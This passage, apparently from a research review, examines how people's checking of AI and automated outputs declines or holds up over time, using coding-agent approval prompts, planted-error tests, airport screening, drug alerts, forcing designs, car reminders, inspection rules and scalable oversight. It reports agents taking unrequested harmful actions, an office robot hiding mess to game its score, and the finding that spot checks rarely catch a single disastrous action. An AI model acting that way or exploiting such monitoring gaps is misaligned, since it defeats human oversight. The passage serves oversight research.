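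The tools also improved while people were getting used to them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from the company's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff who intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes were behaving sensibly. The work also changed, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Anthropic. The staggered start in the American hospital network would be a good way to separate the effects of experience from those of such changes, provided the analysis counted only months in which physicians had the tool.

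Outside researchers usually depend on the companies for usage data. At Davis, the scribe's vendor calculated the editing measure and could supply it for only 960 of 7,545 notes. In Sweden, the system recorded which drafts clinicians transferred to the patient's file, but the researchers did not receive this record, so they could not tell whether a clinician had accepted an unedited draft or thrown it away. Companies also have an interest in how people read the figures. Anthropic published its February figures with a recommendation against requiring people to approve every action, and its August figures in an announcement of the automatic check that replaces most approvals. Neither publication breaks down approval rates in ordinary use by the number of prompts a user has already seen. That breakdown would help show whether individual users reject fewer commands as they gain experience.

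## Experiments and panels that follow users of generative AI

Experiments with planted errors can show whether people notice a wrong output, which most usage records cannot. Panels question the same people several times, so they can show whether individuals change. Research on users of generative AI has mostly used only one of these methods. The experiments last between one session and four weeks, while the panels run for months but rely largely on what people say about themselves.

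### Dangerous commands among routine ones

To test whether people read a coding agent's approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

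The steep decline explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had blocked 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179, 36 more than they did, and still let through 874. Most of them apparently weren't reading closely even at the start, perhaps because they were already used to such prompts or because nothing in the test environment belonged to them. By contrast, in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, students who had learned beforehand which four permissions to reject at first rejected 87% of risky apps.

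The results of the two experiments are closer on the speed of the decline. Among the testers, the fall from 17% to 5% cut the odds of blocking a command to about a quarter. On the phones, the odds of rejecting a risky app would also fall to about a quarter after 50 windows with the same design. The students took about two weeks to see 50 windows, whereas the testers answered their prompts in one session. This gives some support to the idea that attention falls with the number of prompts, however much time passes between them. The match could be partly luck, since "early" is a vague starting point and some testers in the late group had answered more than 50 prompts.

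Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the experimenters timed the command by the clock, the late group would contain more of the testers who clicked fastest, who might have missed it whenever it appeared. Assigning each tester a random prompt number in advance would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not say how it chose the moment or how large the groups were. If every tester had been in one of the two groups, the late group would have had about 300 people, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

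It would also help to know how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected fewer of these too, they may have become more willing to approve commands in general, even if they still read the prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have caught about 5% of its misses. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the software's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. People and the software evidently tended to miss the same commands, so the human check added even less than its overall catch rate suggests.

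Anthropic, which had an interest in people scoring low, also offers some evidence from real projects, where users had something to lose. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

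### Four weeks of judging the news

In a longer experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 67 people from the United States and Britain completed three sessions, two weeks apart (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*). In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help.

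Participants were on average 21.3 percentage points more accurate after consulting the chatbot than before. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 percentage points lower in week four than in the first session. Accuracy on fake items dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

At the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot that day, the fall over the four weeks was only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. If they had lost the skill of spotting fakes, they should have done badly then too. The larger fall right after using the chatbot suggests something more temporary, such as tiredness or less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suspected a similar loss of effort in endoscopists working without their usual AI.

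The experiment had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so the decline may have had little to do with the AI. People may have become bored by the third 40-minute session.

Rani and colleagues also searched the conversations for phrases that signal agreement or questioning. Agreement with the chatbot, such as "you're right" or "that makes sense", rose to 28.5% by week four. The paper gives the starting level as 20.9% in one place and 23.0% in another. Questioning, such as "how do you know", rose from 12.8% to 17.7% and then fell to 15.6%. The drop could be due to chance, and participants still questioned the chatbot slightly more often than at the beginning.

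The rise in agreement does not show that participants had become careless. The researchers selected 55 news items and removed the six that their system misjudged, so the chatbot was nearly always right about the remaining items. A sensible person would agree with such a chatbot more often as they got to know it. Because the experiment included no planted errors, it cannot show whether participants would have noticed a wrong answer.

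Some people stay cautious after they stop getting advice from AI. In *Beyond AI*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to rate the credibility of nine social media posts about climate on a scale from −5 to +5. Participants rated three posts alone, then three with advice from AI models, then three alone again. Their average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 with the AI, and was still −1.98 when they rated alone again. They also cited evidence in their written explanations more often at the end than at the beginning.

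All nine posts paired a real scientific map with a misleading headline, so someone who had become suspicious of everything would have seemed to improve. Liu and colleagues therefore do not call the greater skepticism better judgment. They report no delay between the phases, so the caution may have lasted only minutes, and they had no comparison group without AI.

The two experiments' results may differ because of what the AI told people. In the climate experiment, the AI assessed only misleading posts, so participants probably received one criticism after another and carried that critical attitude over to the next posts. In the news experiment, half the items were real. Neither experiment recorded whether people looked anything up for themselves.

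### Whether people check the answers that are wrong

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Most participants checked on either all six questions or none: 82 opened a website other than an AI tool on every question, 63 never did, and 54 did on some. If everyone had checked each question with a probability of one half, about three people would have checked all six and another three none. How often a person checks can therefore be a fairly stable trait, at least within one sitting. Participants showed no sign of opening fewer websites on later questions, although six questions are too few for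 a slow decline to appear.

There was no detectable difference between how often participants checked the chatbot's correct answers and how often they checked its wrong ones. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, but they were asked about trust after the task, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just done. Participants tried to target their checks by opening websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but their sense of difficulty did not lead them to its errors.

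Checking also seems to have caught few errors. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened more websites were not detectably more accurate. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person, so ordinary facts may be easier to check.

Half of the participants used a warm chatbot that added emojis and praised their questions, and the rest used a neutral one. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with wrong answers more often, but did not check answers detectably less. The chatbot's manner apparently influenced whether people accepted an answer more than whether they looked for evidence.

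Trust in a tool depends partly on how reliable it has been, but people can also carry trust over from a different task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three tasks with a simulated AI. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Each task had ten items. For each item, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

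Participants who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture task expecting 90% accuracy would therefore start the next task expecting accuracy about 18 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task expecting 30%. But about two thirds of the difference disappeared when the task changed, so people did not treat the AI as equally good at everything.

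Participants handed more decisions to the AI when they believed it was more accurate. Within a task, they updated their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. This average may not describe individual responses, since most stated beliefs in *The Belief Update Gate* did not change.

The experiment measured delegation, meaning whether people let the AI answer for them. They could not accept an answer provisionally and then check it, as they could with a draft. Each task also had its own fixed accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of accuracy and the kind of work on differences in delegation between tasks.

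People can also become more willing to follow an AI without learning whether its advice is correct. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. As the days passed, participants reported being more inclined to take its advice and rated it more competent and useful, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. Growing familiarity is therefore a plausible reason for at least some of the increase.

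The increase between the first and last day was small, about a third of a point on the rating scale in the group whose chatbot kept no information about participants. Five days is also too short to find out whether most relationship advice was good. The researchers tested over-reliance by checking whether participants would accept impossible suggestions for using a household object, but they did this only after the last session, so the result cannot show whether the five days had made anyone less careful.

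### Panels over several months

Researchers at Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien surveyed a panel of Americans six times, about every two months, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports that the sample shrank from 1,007 people in the first wave to 434 in the last. The institute's project description, *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, lists trust and willingness to use AI among the things the study tracks.

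Participants answered questions about their favorite AI system, including how useful and how creepy they found it, and whether they intended to give it particular tasks. The analysis examines whether changes in trust come before changes in delegation, and whether losing trust has a larger effect than gaining it. The conference abstract gives no results, so it does not show whether people delegated more as the months passed.

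A panel that loses 57% of its members can show a trend even if nobody changes. Suppose half of the original members are willing to delegate important decisions. If 55% of the willing members and 31% of the others stay to the end, the willing make up 64% of the last wave. Ehrhardt reduces this problem by comparing each person with their own average, for example by checking whether someone who trusts the AI more than usual in one wave delegates more in the next. People who left may still have changed differently from those who stayed, especially if they left because they had given up on AI.

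*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller panel study that asked students and staff at a German university campus directly about checking, three times over about six months. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first wave to 95.7% in the last. The share who said they could check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%.

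The first and last of these figures represent 18 of 21 people and 15 of 22. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and the change in the group's membership could also have contributed. Hümmer and colleagues did no significance tests and describe their findings as exploratory.

People who feel less able to check an answer may also have a more realistic view of how hard checking is, and may take more care as a result. The share who said they tackled hard problems by thinking first, then searching the internet and then asking ChatGPT rose from 14.3% to 39.1%, making this the most common approach by the last wave. Someone who has already searched has something to compare with ChatGPT's answer, and the figures do not suggest that people had stopped looking elsewhere. But the share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52.4% to 69.6%, so people may have handed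 the tool some of the checking they used to do themselves.

We can learn even less about change from a single survey. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs. Suppose a survey like this finds that the workers who trust AI most say they check it least. Trust may have made them check less, or they may trust the AI because they check too little to see its errors. Or they may use it mostly for easy tasks, where it is sensible both to trust it and to skip checks. Asking the same people again after six months would help to show whether the trust or the lack of checking came first.

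### Opposite trends behind an average

A study that followed 875 store managers who could delegate tasks to an AI system suggests that experience with AI can affect people in opposite ways. Managers who recognized what the system could do became more willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others reduced its role. The researchers inferred each manager's willingness from their behavior using a hidden Markov model, which treats willingness as an unseen state that can change from one period to the next. They describe a feedback loop in which managers' view of the AI's performance affects their willingness to delegate, and delegating in turn affects that view.

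The managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better, so increasing reliance isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Better managers may also have been quicker to see where the AI was useful. Delegation is only loosely related to checking, because a manager can hand over a task and still examine the result.

The missing-feedback loop, in which people count unexamined outputs as correct, could make people's checking habits diverge in a similar way, even if they all use the same tool for the same work. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and users notice 80% of the errors they examine, someone who checks half of the outputs perceives an error rate of 2%.

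If checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 2%, everyone should check. But only users who start by examining more than half of the outputs perceive a rate that high, which gives them reason to check more. Those who start below half perceive a lower rate and have reason to check less, so a small difference in the first weeks could grow into a large one.

| Check rate | Perceived error rate | Share of all outputs that are wrong and get through |
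|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 4.6% |

If half of an office ends up checking 90% of outputs and the other half 10%, the average check rate is 50% and the average share of errors that get through is 3%, the same as if everyone checked half. A manager who looked only at the average would not know that one group was letting through more than three times as many errors as the other. A general reminder to check more would also be a poor use of time for the group already checking 90%.

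The news experiment offers some evidence that individuals move in different directions. Rani and colleagues compared what each participant wrote about the chatbot in the first week and the last. By their count, 18 people went from skepticism to trust, 14 became more passive, and eight became more critical. The other 27 changed little, with some remaining cooperative and others self-reliant. If these changes were only random variation in what people wrote, about as many people should have moved away from the chatbot as toward it.

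The sorting was not very reliable, though. The researchers use one participant as an example of both the growing skeptics and the people who became dependent, quoting the same remark about having been "fairly passive" both times. They also give no separate accuracy figures for the groups, so it is unclear whether the skeptics were any better at spotting fakes.

The average therefore probably hides opposite changes in trust and delegation. The evidence for opposite changes in checking is weaker. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some people checked everything and others checked nothing. They may have become different through years of using such tools, or they may always have been different. The Swedish clinicians' median editing time stayed at about 84 seconds, but some of them could have become more careful and others less so.

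Researchers could distinguish a real decline in checking from a temporary dip by measuring the same people at least three times on comparable work. If someone's checking happens to be unusually low in the second month, it should tend to return to its usual level in the third, whereas a real decline should persist or deepen.

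## Measures that keep people checking

In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, varying the appearance of warnings slowed the loss of attention but did not stop it. Airports, hospitals, carmakers and factories have tried other measures to raise the check rate or the catch rate, and people have found ways around several of them.

### Planted errors at airport checkpoints

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a real bomb. Most airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns at once whether they caught it, and the software records the result. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard may have to take remedial training.

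As with other planted errors, the score estimates the catch rate. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a miss rate of 11.7% at one large European airport. Scores can also reveal short lapses. CASRA (2018), a research center in Zurich, describes checkpoint data in which screeners caught fewer planted threats after ten minutes when their workload was high.

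Measuring one screener's accuracy takes many planted images. If a screener catches 8 of 10 planted images of weapons, the margin of error on that 80% score is about 25 percentage points either way. If the screener catches 80 of 100, it is about 8 points. An airport that plants only a few images per shift has to combine weeks of results before it can judge any individual screener.

Planting errors also makes them more common, which should weaken the prevalence effect. The reviewer in the earlier threshold example caught 66% of errors when 10% of outputs were wrong. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same formula implies that she catches about 30%. If someone plants 100 more errors, errors again make up 10% of what she sees, and her catch rate returns to about 66%. She would then find about seven of the ten real errors instead of three, but she would have to read 10% more outputs.

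Experiments support the benefit but suggest a different cause. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in pictures, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 trials with known targets to the 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the real Ts, with no detectable rise in false alarms, which a lower threshold should have produced. In a later experiment with an eye tracker, 32 students found 75.6% of targets when the researchers planted extra ones and 68.0% when they did not. With planted targets, the students looked sooner at shapes that resembled those targets but did not examine more of each picture.

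Airports also value the feedback, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that it may improve performance by motivating screeners. In the students' experiments, however, the benefit seemed to come from seeing targets more often, not from the feedback.

Planted errors help people catch only errors of the same kind. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, and every planted target was a T, they found no more Os than before. By analogy, if a company plants wrong dates in AI drafts, its reviewers may get better at catching wrong dates but still miss invented quotations.

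Planted errors also have to look real. Screeners have reported sometimes spotting a fictional weapon because the image looks artificial. Someone who learns to look for such flaws scores well without getting better at finding bombs. In earlier work by the same laboratory, screeners judged about one planted image in six to have such a flaw. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

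Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 professional screeners examine 600 of these images to test how much the flaws mattered. Odd angles made weapons easier to find, while impossible positions made no detectable difference. The researchers calculate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The score therefore slightly overstates how well screeners perform, but it is still useful. About 45% of images of loose items in a tray had flaws, compared with about 7% of images of bags, so airports could avoid many flaws by planting weapons mainly in bags.

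Companies that pay people to label pictures or text, often as training data for AI, use a similar method. They mix in items whose correct label they already know, and may drop labelers who get too many of these wrong. Reliable answers are expensive to prepare, so a company may give everyone the same test items. If each ordinary picture goes to only one person, two labelers who compare notes can identify the tests, because those are the only pictures they have both seen. They can then label those carefully and guess the rest.

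### Fewer alerts

In theory, removing warnings that rarely matter should help people in the same way as planting errors. If 10 of 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands and software removes 900 of the harmless ones, 10% of the remaining prompts are dangerous instead of 1%. The reviewer in the earlier calculation would again catch 66% of the dangerous commands instead of 30%, and would have far less to read. This works only if the software doesn't also remove the dangerous prompts.

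Hospitals have tried reducing the number of drug-interaction alerts, and clinicians' responses improved only a little. After one health system changed to new software that produced six times as many alerts, clinicians' acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. It then switched off the least severe alerts, which halved the total, and acceptance of the most severe ones rose from 9.1% to 12.7%.

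The most severe alerts stayed in place throughout, so the removal of poor alerts from the average cannot explain this rise. Even after the cut, clinicians were getting about three times as many alerts as under the old software, and a larger reduction might have had a larger effect. Other changes at the time could also have contributed to the rise, since the comparison was only between before and after the cut.

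Another hospital removed its intermediate-severity alerts and kept only the severe ones. Among orders that triggered an alert, the share on which clinicians accepted it rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Here the whole increase could come from the change in the mix of alerts, since clinicians may already have accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones.

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. A national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists had decided which combinations were high-risk, according to Healthcare in Europe. The units switched to the software in random order between September 2018 and September 2019, and the researchers counted how often patients actually received a high-risk combination. After adjustment for differences between units, the rate was 12% lower with the new software (95%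 confidence interval 5% to 18%).

The random order makes it unlikely that the result reflects a general improvement over the year. However, only five of the nine units had used such alerts before. Doctors in the other four gained useful warnings, so the 12% is not purely the effect of having fewer alerts.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to advice from AI. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested a replacement. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others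 had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it.

When the AI was wrong, participants picked the ingredient it had wrongly identified 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient in 8% of cases with immediate advice, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another.

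Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily reject the one that best protected them from the AI's errors.

People may also judge better if they commit to an answer before the AI gives its own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three defendants from witness statements. The supposed AI assessed the first two correctly and the third wrongly. Participants were less accurate on the third case if they saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. Part of the advantage of judging first is automatic, since advice cannot influence a judgment that comes before it.

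The experiment imitated RisCanvi, software that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the rating first, then confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time. Like the 97% approval rate for coding prompts, this figure does not show how many wrong ratings officials accept. But officials who never record their own judgment have little to compare the rating with.

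People who answer before seeing an AI's answer often abandon their own when the two differ. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's prediction. In the 206 cases where the prediction differed from their answer, they switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident. Switching when unsure is often sensible, but it also means that answering first protects people least on the problems they find hardest, which may be where they most need protection.

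Recent tests of other forcing designs have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the five contained a planted error. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

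Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Those who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison, but the least accurate in the model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions works best, but they did not show that it works better than doing nothing. Participants found considering changes more helpful.

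Designers have also tried withholding part of an explanation so that users must work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers than no explanation did, but according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), complete explanations worked better than partial ones. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which three designs meant to force people to think failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

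The largest test of having people judge first comes from routine medical practice. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists using the AI first read the X-rays without being told of anything suspicious. If they judged the images clear but the AI rated them highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

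The alert appeared for only 2,233 of 260,739 women (under 1%). Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (48%), and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. The acceptance rate was higher than the 9% to 13% for severe drug alerts, which fits the idea that people respond to warnings that are rare and often right. Showing the alert only after the radiologist had reached a verdict may also have helped.

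With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups could still differ in ways the study didn't measure. The company that makes the software also took part in the research. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

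The same software also gave some advice in advance by tagging the least suspicious examinations as "normal". Radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with no tag or alert. Normal images may be quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time readings without the AI for comparison. The radiologists still checked tagged examinations. They referred 8,032 of them for further discussion, and 20 of the women in that group had cancer.

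### Attention reminders in cars

A car with partial automation cannot directly measure its driver's attention. In 2020, Tesla's Autopilot relied on a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, the car displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the warnings became louder and more urgent, and finally the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

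IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 for the same driver.

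From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that drivers became less attentive. In the seconds around a reminder, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things or took both hands off the wheel. They also let go again sooner once the reminder had stopped. A carmaker that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that drivers had become much more attentive.

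The drivers had learned what the sensor measured and did just enough to register on it. Some drivers in the Utah trial also silenced warnings by touching the wheel. People can do the same with any measure that rewards a sign of attention rather than attention itself. For example, an office worker who must tick a box to confirm that she has read a draft can tick it without reading. Planted errors are harder to catch without looking, at least while people cannot tell them from real ones.

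### Switching rules from factory inspection

Factories have long had to decide how much of a reliable supplier's work to check. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods, has a written rule for this. An inspector takes a random sample from each lot (a batch of goods), counts the defective items and accepts or rejects the whole lot. For lots of 1,000 items and a quality limit of 1%, the usual sample is 80 items, and the lot passes with at most two defective. Tightened inspection uses the same sample size but allows only one defective item. Reduced inspection also allows one, in a sample of only 32.

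The supplier starts on normal inspection, and its recent results decide what happens next:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector rejects two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to a complete stop | The inspector rejects five lots in total while inspection is tightened; the supplier must then fix the problem |
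| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row have at most one defective item in the sample, production is steady, and the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced to normal | The inspector rejects one lot, or production becomes irregular |

The ten-lot condition applies to this sampling plan, and others can require more lots. In every plan, a supplier earns reduced inspection slowly, and the written rule can end it after one bad lot, no matter how long the good run was. Under Bayesian updating, one error after a long run of successes would hardly matter.

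Skip-lot sampling goes further and leaves some lots unchecked. The inspector examines every lot until a set number in a row have passed, then only a random fraction of them, and returns to examining every lot as soon as one fails. Harold Dodge, an American engineer, had published a similar rule for single items in 1943, and it translates easily to AI drafts. Suppose the office worker checks every draft until she has found *n* in a row without an error. She then checks a random fraction *f* until she finds an error, and starts again. Her long-run check rate is

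*v* = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ],

where *p* is the error rate and *s* is her catch rate. With *n* = 50 and *f* = 10%, this gives:

| True error rate | Check rate if she notices every error | Check rate if she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 12% |
| 5% | 59% | 28% |
| 10% | 96% | 59% |

Under this rule, how much she checks depends on how reliable she has found the tool to be, not on mood, habit or her memory of the last few drafts. Because she never stops sampling, she also keeps getting evidence of whether the tool has got worse, which breaks the missing-feedback loop.

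But the rule responds only to errors she notices. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who notices every error in the drafts she checks lets through wrong drafts equal to 2.0% of all drafts. One who notices half the errors lets through 4.3%, partly because the rule tells her to check less. Planted errors could correct for this by showing how much she misses. She also has a reason to overlook an error during the sampling phase, since reporting it means checking at least 50 drafts in a row. An employer could reduce the temptation by giving her extra time for those checks.

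### Months or minutes

Removing low-value alerts has the best evidence over months, because the Dutch trial lasted a year and introduced the change to units in random order. Judging first was used in German mammography for 20 months, but totals for the whole period cannot show whether radiologists dismissed more alerts as they got used to them. The forcing experiments with AI advice lasted about an hour or less. Attention reminders were studied for a month, during which drivers learned to satisfy the sensor while paying less attention.

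Airports have used planted weapons for years, and screeners' scores on them can be tracked from month to month. But the experiments showing that planted targets improve detection each lasted a single session. Switching rules have governed factory inspection for decades. These rules set how much an inspector examines, so a long record of following them doesn't show that inspectors kept noticing defects in what they examined.

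## Human spot checks in the oversight of AI systems

AI systems produce far more output than people can inspect, so people inspect a sample. Dario Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One of their examples is a robot that cleans an office. Its owner could judge it best by examining the office for a few hours, but has no time to do that after every training run. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it could score well on those by hiding the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed combining these frequent signals with occasional thorough inspections, which works only if the inspections can detect hidden dirt. They suggested testing whether a system could learn nearly as fast if it saw its true score on only a random 10% of attempts.

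In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used "scalable oversight" to refer to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In their experiment, people answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided, so people can get useful help from a system they can't fully trust.

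### Where people check samples

Much of the checking happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. A rater's mistake can therefore affect many answers that no person sees. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), raters make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. Different raters can make the same mistake, so a majority vote does not always remove it. Some knowledge workers also use chatbots to do their work, which defeats the purpose of asking a person.

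People also judge debates, in which AI systems argue for different answers to a question that the judge could not settle alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with 10 scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four oversight games. For a given gap in strength between overseer and system, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. In a simpler method, one model criticizes another's answer and a person decides whether the criticism is fair.

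Developers often let one model grade another's work and have people audit the grades. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes such an audit for an AI system that analyzes brain scans. People re-examined 272 of the automatic grades, a random 20%, and agreed with 261 (96%). The 11 disagreements were small differences of degree, and none changed whether a claim counted as supported. The auditors compared each item with the grade already on record. If they saw that grade before forming their own view, automation bias may account for some of the agreement.

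Finally, people review what AI agents build. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyzed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure of checking, because a reviewer may read good code without commenting on it. But some researchers admit that they rarely read the code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

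### What a spot check can catch

Suppose a system produces *k* bad outputs among many good ones, and a reviewer with check rate *v* and catch rate *s* examines a random sample. Each bad output escapes her with probability 1 − *v* × *s*. If the outputs are independent, all *k* escape with probability (1 − *v* × *s*)ᵏ, and her chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *v* × *s*)ᵏ.

For 20 bad outputs, this gives:

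| Check rate | Catch rate | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 81% |
| 10% | 40% | 56% |
| 3% | 80% | 38% |
| 3% | 40% | 21% |

Catching a fault once is often enough, because it can prompt a search for its other occurrences. For the reviewer to have a 95% chance of catching a fault at least once, it has to occur 36 times at the rates in the top row and 249 times at those in the bottom row.

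If there is only one bad output, the reviewer catches it 8% of the time at best and 1.2% at worst. Spot checks can therefore find a recurring fault, such as a model that regularly invents references, but they offer little protection against a single disastrous action, however careful the reviewer is.

### What clean checks prove

Reviewers often find nothing wrong, and their managers then want to know how low the error rate must be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of noticing no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence, which is approximately

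*p* = 3 / (*n* × *s*).

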